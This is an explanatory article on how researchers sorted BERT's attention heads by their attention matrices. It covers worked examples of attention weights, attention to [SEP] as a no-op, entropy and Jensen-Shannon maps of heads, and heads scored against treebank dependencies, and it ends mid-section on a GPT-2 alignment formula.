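# Classifying BERT's attention heads by their attention matrices: the patterns found and what they show

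## Attention matrices and how BERT produces them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns each word, or piece of a word, in a passage into a list of numbers that represents that word in its context. The base version contains 144 attention heads, units that carry information from one word to another. For every passage, each head computes a table, called its attention matrix, that shows how strongly each word draws on each other word. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups used these matrices to sort heads into types, look for grammatical patterns, and trace information back to the input words.

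### Tokens, vectors and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word is a single token, while a rarer one is split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The input format also adds special tokens that don't stand for words. [CLS] starts every input and [SEP] ends each segment of text, so "dogs bark" becomes four tokens: [CLS] dogs bark [SEP].

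Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence and one for the segment it belongs to. Without the position vector, a head could not distinguish the previous word from the next, because the attention computation on its own ignores order.

The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and outputs one of the same length. The layers follow the encoder half of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In each layer, 12 attention heads work in parallel to mix information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Any information about "dogs" that the vector for "bark" gains in these layers must therefore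 come through an attention head.

### One head, step by step

A head multiplies each token's incoming vector by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the attending token's query with the keys of all tokens, and the results determine how much of each token's value goes into the head's output for the attending token. In BERT-base, the three vectors have 64 numbers each, because the model divides its vector size of 768 equally among 12 heads.

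In this example, which uses invented figures, "bark" is the attending token and its query is (2, 0, 1, 0). Vectors in this layer have four numbers, except value vectors, which have two.

| Attended token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (1, 0) |
| dogs | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (3, 1) |
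| bark | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 2) |
| [SEP] | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 0) |

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of query and key and adds the results. For "dogs", this gives 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 4. The head then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-number vectors has a standard deviation of 8. Large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token and make the training gradients very small. Even in this example, "dogs" would get a weight of 0.78 without the division.

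Next comes the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, here 13.83. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and they sum to 1. For attending token *i* and attended token *j*, with *n* tokens in the input and keys of length $d_k$, the formula is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

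The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

For "bark" this gives (0.07×1 + 0.53×3, 0.53×1 + 0.20×2), or (1.66, 0.93). The [SEP] token received a fifth of the weight but contributed nothing, because its value vector is zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that, because of cases like this, weights alone shouldn't be read as contributions.

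An output projection, another learned matrix, then converts the head's short vector to the layer's full length. If it copies the two numbers into the first two places, the result is (1.66, 0.93, 0, 0). The layer adds this to the input vector for "bark", a step called the residual connection. If the input vector was (0.5, 1, 2, 1), the sum is (2.16, 1.93, 2, 1). In BERT-base, the projected outputs of all 12 heads go into the same sum, and a normalisation step rescales the total before the feed-forward network receives it.

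The residual connection lets a token keep much of its earlier content even when a head gives it no weight. Attention matrices do not show this contribution.

### Reading rows and columns

The four weights for "bark" make up one row of the head's attention matrix. Repeating the computation with the queries of the other three tokens gives the other three rows. In the matrix below, rows are labeled with the attending tokens and columns with the attended tokens.

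| | [CLS] | dogs | bark | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **dogs** | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **bark** | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **[SEP]** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each row of the matrix shows where one token's attention goes. In every row from "dogs" onward, the largest weight is on the preceding token, so these weights form a diagonal pattern one step below the main diagonal. The matrix is not symmetric, since the weight from "bark" to "dogs" is 0.53 but the weight in the other direction is 0.12.

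A different head, given the same sentence, might produce a vertical pattern:

| | [CLS] | dogs | bark | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| **dogs** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| **bark** | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| **[SEP]** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

A column shows how much attention a token receives. Every row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything between 0 and the number of tokens. Here the [SEP] column sums to 3.40, because every token attends to [SEP], while the "dogs" column sums to 0.20.

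The patterns are named for how the matrices look when drawn. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which sorts attention matrices into five classes, shows each one as a square grid with darker cells for larger weights, so the second matrix would appear as a dark vertical stripe. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) divides the diagonals more finely, separating lines on the main diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, from lines below it (sub-diagonal) and above it (super-diagonal). When the rows represent the attending tokens, a sub-diagonal line shows attention to earlier tokens and a super-diagonal line shows attention to later ones.

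The attention matrix for four tokens is easy to read. A passage of 128 tokens gives 16,384 weights per head, or about 2.4 million across the 144 heads, and each new passage of that length gives as many again. Researchers are interested in sorting the matrices into types because there are too many weights to read one by one.

### Training and fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 110 million parameters, and nearly all the work on attention matrices concerns this version. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters. Both models learned two tasks at once from 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

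In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. Any ordinary word in the input may therefore be wrong or be one the model has to predict, so the model has to keep a usable representation of every token.

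The other task is next-sentence prediction. Each training input holds two segments of text, and the model has to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. In half of the inputs it did, as when a man goes to the store and then buys a gallon of milk. In the other half, the second segment is chosen at random and might be about penguins. The classifier for this task receives only the final vector of [CLS], so that vector has to carry information about the whole input, while [SEP] marks where each segment ends. Devlin and colleagues found that without this task, accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Later work did not confirm this benefit. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) dropped the task from ModernBERT, an updated encoder, because it added computation without improving results, but they kept [CLS] and [SEP].

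After this pre-training, a developer fine-tunes the model by adding one output layer, usually on top of the final [CLS] vector, and training the whole model further on labelled examples of a particular task. This takes an hour or less on one of Google's AI processors. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, including the query and key matrices, so the same sentence can give different attention matrices before and after.

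Researchers usually fine-tune BERT on tasks from GLUE (Wang, Singh et al., 2018), a benchmark of nine English tasks assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 |
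| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 |

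Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven of these, leaving out CoLA and WNLI. Large language models reached the ceiling of GLUE long ago, but developers of small encoders still report GLUE scores. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports 84.7 for BERT-base and 89.5 and 91.0 for the two sizes of its new encoder.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder model, so each token can attend to every token in the input, including later ones. In a decoder model such as GPT, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Its attention matrix is therefore zero above the main diagonal, and the row for "dogs" would have zero weight on a later "bark". The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. Patterns found in BERT may have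 no counterpart in a decoder model.

Left-to-right attention lets a decoder generate text, but it hurts performance on tasks where the whole text is already available. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data, and it scored 77.5% on the paraphrase task MRPC, against 86.5% for a version with attention in both directions, with neither trained on next-sentence prediction. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and decoders that differed only in attention direction and training objective, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text.

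Decoders, which generate text, became more popular than encoders like BERT, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes their one-way attention as the dominant form in large language models. Encoders are still used in search, in filtering training data and in other work where a small, fast model has to score a lot of text. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone. Some newer encoders restrict attention more than BERT does. In ModernBERT, only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another. The other layers limit each token to a window of 128 tokens, so on a long text their matrices can have nonzero weights only in a band around the diagonal, regardless of what the heads have learned.

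### Why researchers turned to the matrices

By 2019, researchers knew that BERT worked but not what it had learned about language. They had two established ways to find out. They could test the model's predictions on carefully chosen sentences, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors.

Attention matrices offered a more direct way to study grammar, which consists largely of relations between words. As Coenen, Reif and colleagues put it in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), the matrices "are explicitly built on the relations between pairs of words". Each head has one number for each ordered pair. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues stressed in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that this number is simply the weight one word gets in computing the next representation of another. They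 could therefore use a head as a classifier without training, taking the most-attended word as its answer. Vaswani and colleagues had already noticed heads in their translation model whose behaviour seemed related to sentence structure. However, researchers still have to train a probe if they want to combine many heads.

An attention matrix's shape, the information it carries, and the head's effect on the model's output are easy to confuse. The previous-word head in the example has a diagonal matrix. In "dogs bark", the previous word is also the verb's subject, so someone who saw only this sentence might think the head detects subjects. "Dogs in the park bark" would distinguish a previous-word head from a subject detector, because the previous-word head would attend from "bark" to "park" rather than to "dogs". To find out whether the model needs the head, a researcher has to intervene in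 the model, for instance by switching the head off and measuring how the predictions change.

Four studies from 2019 and 2020 shaped this subject. Clark and colleagues asked what BERT's heads attend to in ordinary text, and whether any single head picks out a grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues asked whether the weights of all 144 heads together encode the grammatical links between words. Kovaleva and colleagues asked which patterns recur across heads, how fine-tuning changes them, and how much a given head matters to a task. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) asked how much of the attention in a high layer still reaches particular input words after the lower layers have mixed them. They worked mainly with their own small six-layer encoder and only secondarily with BERT.

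## Clark et al.: surface patterns and a map of 144 heads

In June 2019, Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia through BERT-base and recorded the attention matrices of all 144 heads. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, laid out as in BERT's training, with a [SEP] after each paragraph. They masked no words and did not fine-tune the model. They averaged over the segments to see which tokens each head attends to and how widely it spreads its attention, and compared every head with every other.

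A head that attended equally to all 128 tokens would give each one a weight of 1/128, or about 0.8%, which is a useful baseline for Clark et al.'s numbers.

### Heads that attend by position

Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. All nine have diagonal patterns in their attention matrices, and seven are in the lower half of the model. Evenly spread attention would give a neighbour under 1%, so a threshold of half is high and leaves out heads that favour a neighbour less strongly.

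Most heads put little attention on the current token. This may be because the residual connection already carries a token's content forward, so a head would add little by copying it, but Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Attention to [SEP]

BERT's heads often give more than half of their attention to tokens that carry little or no meaning. Heads in the early layers often attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deep layers to periods and commas.

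In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives over half of all attention. It occurs twice in a 128-token segment, so it would receive only 1/64 if attention were spread evenly, less than a thirtieth of its actual share. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, found much the same when they ran 512 other Wikipedia passages through BERT-base. Of the 144 heads, 68 gave most of their attention to [SEP] and another 12 gave most of it to [CLS].

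Clark and colleagues pointed out that [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and that training never masks them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". That might be why the model treats these tokens differently. The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, has the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that the special tokens get much less attention when the model processes program code.

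One possible explanation is that [SEP] collects information about its whole segment, which other tokens then retrieve by attending to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted this because [SEP] would have to attend broadly over the segment to collect that information, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. However, [SEP] could collect the information through a few early heads, and the residual connection would then carry it up to the layers where other tokens attend to [SEP]. The heads in those layers would not need to collect it again.

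Clark and colleagues based their explanation of attention to [SEP] on heads with a recognisable function. In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), the direct object of a verb attends to the verb, so in "she read the book", "book" would attend to "read". Words that aren't nouns can't be direct objects, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. They have to attend to something, because the softmax makes every row sum to 1. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In their account, when a head's function doesn't apply to a token, the token attends to [SEP] and the head adds almost nothing.

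If so, changing the amount of attention to [SEP] should barely affect the model's predictions. The researchers tested this by computing gradients, which measure how fast the model's loss (its error on masked-word prediction) changes as each attention weight changes. Attention to [SEP] becomes high at layer 5, and from that layer on, the gradients for it are very small.

A head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$, so for a loss $L$

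$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small if the value vector of [SEP] is short, or if adding that vector to the head's output hardly changes the loss. Either would fit the no-op hypothesis. In the "dogs bark" example, the value vector of [SEP] is zero, so the gradient is zero.

The small gradients also count against the storage explanation. If other tokens were getting useful information from [SEP], changing how much they attend to it should change the loss. But a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, and moving half of a head's attention away from [SEP] would be a large one. The formula also treats each attention weight as if it could change alone. In a working head, any weight taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors may matter a great deal. The small gradients are therefore good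 evidence that attention to [SEP] adds little to the output, but they don't show that BERT could do without such a token.

Later researchers tested the no-op hypothesis in other ways and found similar behaviour in decoder models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats [SEP] and [CLS] in BERT as early cases of attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

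### Broad and narrow heads

To measure how widely a head spreads its attention, Clark and colleagues computed the entropy of its rows. For a row with weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when a row puts all its weight on one token and ln *n* when the row spreads its weight evenly over *n* tokens (4.85 nats for 128 tokens). The row for "bark" has an entropy of 1.17 nats in the diagonal "dogs bark" matrix and 0.57 nats in the vertical one, where 85% of its weight is on [SEP].

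Some heads, especially in the lower layers, have very high entropy, typically giving no single word more than 10% of their attention. Such a head outputs roughly an average of the value vectors across the whole passage. Clark et al. compared this output to a bag of vectors, by analogy with the "bag of words" in older language software, which records the words of a text but not their order.

Clark et al. also measured the entropy of the [CLS] row separately. In most layers it was close to the average for all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. This fits the role of [CLS] in next-sentence prediction, because the last layer is the last place where its vector can take in information from the rest of the input.

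*Federated pretraining and fine tuning of BERT using clinical notes* (2020) repeated the entropy measurement on BERT-base and two BERT models for clinical text. Entropy fell with depth in all three.

Lower entropy does not have to mean that a head picks out fewer words. Papamichalis and Ruane show that the entropy of a row splits exactly into two parts. If *s* is the weight on a sink such as [SEP], and π is the list of remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to 1, then

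$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi)$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the split in attention between the sink and all other tokens. If a head gives 0.8 to one [SEP] token and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over 127 tokens, its entropy is 0.50 + 0.2 × 4.84, or 1.47 nats, about the same as if it attended evenly to four tokens. The head looks focused even though it weights all the words equally. Part of the drop in entropy after BERT's lower layers may therefore come from growing attention to [SEP]. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting *s* and *H*(π) separately.

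### Measuring the distance between two heads

Clark and colleagues next asked whether heads fall into groups and whether heads in the same layer resemble each other. There are 10,296 pairs of heads. For each pair, they took the two rows of weights that the heads produce for the same token, measured how far apart the rows are, and added up the results for all tokens in the data:

$$D(H_i, H_j) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{data}} \mathrm{JS}\big(H_i(t), H_j(t)\big)$$

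JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *p* and *q* with their average, *m*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

Suppose that for some token in a three-token input, one head gives the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Their average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45).

| Attended token | *p* | *q* | *m* | *p* ln(*p*/*m*) | *q* ln(*q*/*m*) |
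|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.460 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.150 | 0.460 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.310 | 0.310 |

The divergence is half of 0.310 plus half of 0.310, or about 0.31 nats. Divergence ranges from 0 for identical rows to ln 2, or about 0.69, for rows that share no attended token. These two heads are a little under halfway along that scale.

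The comparison runs token by token, so it separates a head that attends to the previous word from one that attends to the next. The researchers' published code, *attention analysis*, averages over tokens instead of summing as in the paper. This rescales every distance by the same factor and doesn't affect which heads are close.

Clark and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to plot each head as a point on a plane. The method adjusts the points' positions until the distances between them match the measured distances between heads as closely as possible. Someone could roughly redraw a map of a country in the same way from a table of the distances between its towns. The plot's axes have no meaning of their own.

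### What the map showed

The map had several clear clusters of heads that behave similarly, often in ways that Clark and colleagues had already identified by other means. Heads in the same layer often lay fairly close together, which means they distribute their attention in similar ways.

Later work also found that how similar two heads are depends on their layers. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the 144 heads on up to 1,000 examples from each of eight GLUE tasks, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and six other measures. Heads in the same or consecutive layers tended to be more alike than heads in distant layers. On the measures that compare matrices row by row, the first four layers, the middle six and the last two formed separate blocks. Fine-tuning hardly changed this structure. On the grammaticality task CoLA, the distances before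 and after fine-tuning differed by 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) used another measure, total variation distance, and also found that heads in adjacent layers are especially similar. *VTrans* (2024) redrew the two-dimensional map with sentences from film reviews. Layers 1 to 4 grouped together, and so did layers 9 to 12.

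Clark and colleagues found it a bit surprising that heads in the same layer behave similarly. Tu and colleagues had reported in 2018 that a translation model can improve when its training encourages heads to behave differently, so near-identical heads seem wasteful. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training, might be a cause. If any connection between two tokens may be dropped, a second head that makes the same connection could help.

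Clark et al. did not test this suggestion, but Bian and colleagues did. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 (the standard rate is 0.1). They varied attention dropout and hidden dropout, which applies to the layers that combine the heads' outputs, separately and together. If dropout makes heads alike, the average distance between heads should shrink as the rate rises.

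The Jensen-Shannon distance between heads shrank as the dropout rate rose to 0.2, then grew, and then shrank sharply. Distance correlation, which compares whole matrices, showed heads becoming more alike almost steadily as dropout increased. Hidden dropout had a stronger effect than attention dropout on both measures. Dropout therefore seems to have some influence on how similar the heads are, but attention dropout in particular seems unlikely to be the main cause.

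### Limits of the map

A flat map can't preserve all the distances between 144 heads. Suppose four heads each attend to a different token. Every pair then has the maximum divergence, but no four points on a plane are all equally far apart. If the map placed the heads at the corners of a square, the diagonals would be 41% longer than the sides, so two pairs would wrongly look less similar than the other four. Clark and colleagues gave no figure for how well the map fits the measured distances. Heads that lie close together on the map are probably similar, but the measured distance is a safer guide for any particular pair.

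The map also doesn't divide the heads into types, because multidimensional scaling doesn't assign points to groups. Readers have to judge by eye where one cluster ends and the next begins. The behaviour labels came from the separate analyses of position, special tokens and grammar. Some agreement between labels and clusters follows from the definitions. If two heads each give at least 90% of their attention to the same [SEP] token, their divergence must be below 0.07 nats, so they will be close by this measure however they distribute the rest.

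This matters for the similarity within layers, because so many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to [SEP]. When two rows give the same weight *s* to [SEP], their divergence equals (1 − *s*) times the divergence of the remaining weights after rescaling. Papamichalis and Ruane constructed an example in which this changes which heads count as similar. Here it is with words from "dogs bark" as the other attended tokens:

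| Head | [SEP] | dogs | bark | Divergence from head A | Divergence from head A without [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.032 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.193 |

Heads A and B both give "dogs" four times as much weight as "bark", while head C gives more weight to "bark". When the comparison includes [SEP], A is closer to C than to B, because A and C give [SEP] the same weight. Removing [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights makes A and B identical.

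Papamichalis and Ruane then checked how much the choice matters in BERT-base. They grouped the heads with a clustering algorithm, a step that the 2019 paper does not describe, once with [CLS] and [SEP] and once without. The two groupings scored between 0.01 and 0.05 on an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. With the special tokens included, one cluster had an overlap of 87% to 92% with the set of 68 [SEP] heads. Without them, the best overlap fell to 46% to 49%. They concluded that the most prominent structure in this kind of clustering comes from attention to special tokens.

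That conclusion is less certain for the original map. Papamichalis and Ruane first averaged each head's rows into a single row, whereas Clark and colleagues compared heads token by token. Averaging over positions blurs the diagonal patterns, since a head that always attends to the previous word and one that always attends to the next both end up with nearly even attention. Attention to the special tokens is one of the few differences still visible after averaging. Including [SEP] in the grouping is also defensible. If the no-op hypothesis is right, the weight on [SEP] shows how often a head is inactive, which is part of its behavior.

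Bian and colleagues have separate evidence that points to the special tokens. When they fed BERT random sequences of tokens, the pattern of similar and dissimilar heads was nearly the same as for real sentences, so it can't depend much on what the sentences mean. They suggested that [CLS] and [SEP] may dominate the attention of some heads regardless of the text.

Even a perfect map of attention weights would leave out part of what heads do, because each head has its own value matrix and two heads with identical weights can produce different outputs. In the "dogs bark" example, the row for "bark" is (0.07, 0.53, 0.20, 0.20) and the head's output is (1.66, 0.93). Suppose a second head has the same row, but its value vectors are (−1, 2) for "dogs", (1, 0) for "bark" and zero for the special tokens. Its output is (−0.33, 1.06). The divergence between the heads is zero for this token, but they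 change the vector for "bark" in different ways. Conversely, if two heads differ only in how they divide attention between tokens with value vectors of zero, the map separates them although their outputs are the same.

More recent studies have measured heads' outputs as well as their attention weights. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) analysed a modified form of attention and found that it reduced the overlap between heads, both in their attention scores and in the features they compute from their value vectors.

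*HydraHead* (2026) compared heads within the same layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder model, by identifying the words each head makes more likely. The 16 heads of one mid-to-late layer raised the likelihood of many different words. In many layers, at least one pair of heads had almost unrelated outputs. This is a reason not to treat nearby heads on the BERT map as copies of each other, though it doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since both the model and the measure are different.

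## Clark et al.: single heads that follow grammar and coreference

The map shows which heads distribute their attention similarly, but it can't show whether a head follows a grammatical relation. Such a relation has no fixed shape in an attention matrix, since a verb's object may come one word or ten words after the verb. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head's attention with the grammatical relations linguists had annotated in sentences.

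### Scoring a head against a treebank

The sentences came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated for grammar. In the scheme Clark and colleagues used, nearly every word depends on one other word, its governing word, and a label names the relation. In "the board vetoed the new budget", "budget" depends on "vetoed" as its direct object, and "new" depends on "budget" as an adjective modifier. Linguists also call the governing word the head, but "head" here always means an attention head.

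The treebank annotates whole words, while BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into several tokens. To merge the pieces, the researchers summed the attention a split word's tokens receive and averaged the attention they give. Each row of the attention matrix still sums to 1.

A head's prediction for a word is then whichever other word gets the most attention, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. If a relation *R* consists of pairs of a dependent *x* and its governing word *y*, the accuracy of head *h* is

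$$\text{acc}_h(R) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(x,y) \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{w \neq x} \alpha^{h}_{xw} = y\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also scored the opposite direction, in which the governing word attends to its dependent. That makes 288 candidates for each relation, and they reported the best.

As a baseline, Clark et al. always guessed the word at a fixed distance from the dependent, choosing the best offset separately for each relation. An offset of −2, for example, picks the word two places to the left.

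### One sentence through head 8-10

Suppose that BERT splits "vetoed" into "veto" and "##ed", and that in head 8-10, the direct-object head, the row for "budget" has these invented weights:

| [CLS] | the | board | veto | ##ed | the | new | budget | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Merging the pieces gives "vetoed" a weight of 0.55, far more than any other word, so the head correctly predicts "vetoed". The best fixed offset for direct objects, −2, incorrectly gives the second "the". It would have been right for "vetoed the budget".

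The score for direct objects uses only the rows of words that the treebank labels as direct objects. If "board" also attended mostly to "vetoed", the score would stay the same. The score therefore measures recall, as Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) note when they define a similar score in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. A high value means that direct objects usually attend to their verbs, but not that strong attention in this head reliably identifies a direct object.

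### Scores by relation

The table lists 11 of the 14 relations that Clark and colleagues reported, ordered by gain over the baseline. In the examples, the dependent comes first.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | budget → vetoed | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | −2 |
| Determiner | the → budget | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | +1 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → vetoed | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | +1 |
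| Object of preposition | park → in | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | −2 |
| Clause as complement | left → said | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 | −2 |
| Possessive | its → budget | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | +1 |
| Subject | board → vetoed | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | +1 |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | −1 |
| Adjective modifier | new → budget | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | +1 |
| Preposition | in → walked | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | −1 |
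| Noun modifier | budget → committee | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | +1 |

For every relation except the object of a preposition, the dependent attends to its governing word. Clark and colleagues suggested that this is because a dependent has exactly one governing word, while a governing word can have several dependents, and a single most-attended word can't identify them all.

The possessive score depends on a lenient scoring decision. In "the company's budget", the treebank marks "company" as the dependent of "budget", but in head 7-6 the "'s" attends to "budget". The researchers counted this as correct. They saw such disagreements as a sign that BERT had learned its patterns from text, without copying a human annotation scheme.

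### Choosing the best of 288

Picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate accuracy, because chance usually raises the top score a little. Clark and colleagues don't describe checking their chosen heads on a second set of sentences.

Suppose that all 288 candidates had a true accuracy of 40% and that their errors were independent. On 1,000 direct objects, each score would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The best of the 288 would typically score about 44%, which is 2.9 standard errors above its true accuracy. Luck on this scale could explain the 0.2-point gain for noun modifiers but not the 47-point gain for direct objects. Luck matters much more in small samples, and with only 27 cases the best score would be around 67%.

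Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They used 1,000 English sentences from another treebank to test BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more data. They counted a prediction as correct if the treebank linked the two words in either direction. As a control, they also picked the best heads from a BERT-large with random weights, which shows how much choosing the best heads can raise a score by itself.

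| Relation | BERT-large (uncased) | RoBERTa-large | Best fixed offset | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective modifier | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The random model's best heads scored 11% to 22% across the 15 reported relations. Choosing the best head for each relation therefore explains little of the trained heads' scores for direct objects and determiners. The trained heads also beat the fixed offset by about as much as in BERT-base.

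The scores for clauses as subjects (as in "what she said surprised them") are less reliable. They are all multiples of 1/27, so the treebank probably contains only 27 such clauses. Htut and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI raised the best score for this relation from 48.1% to 63.0%, which would be a difference of four clauses. Fine-tuning on the grammar task CoLA made little difference to any relation.

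RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, but its best heads scored lower than those of uncased BERT on 14 of the 15 relations. Evidently, a model can do better on language tasks without having single heads that match the treebank better.

### How much word order explains

English word order is fairly rigid, so a head can look grammatical just by attending to a position. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a clear case in GPT-2 small, a decoder model with 144 heads. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through it and computed what share of each head's attention connects two words with a dependency relation:

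$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, \text{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

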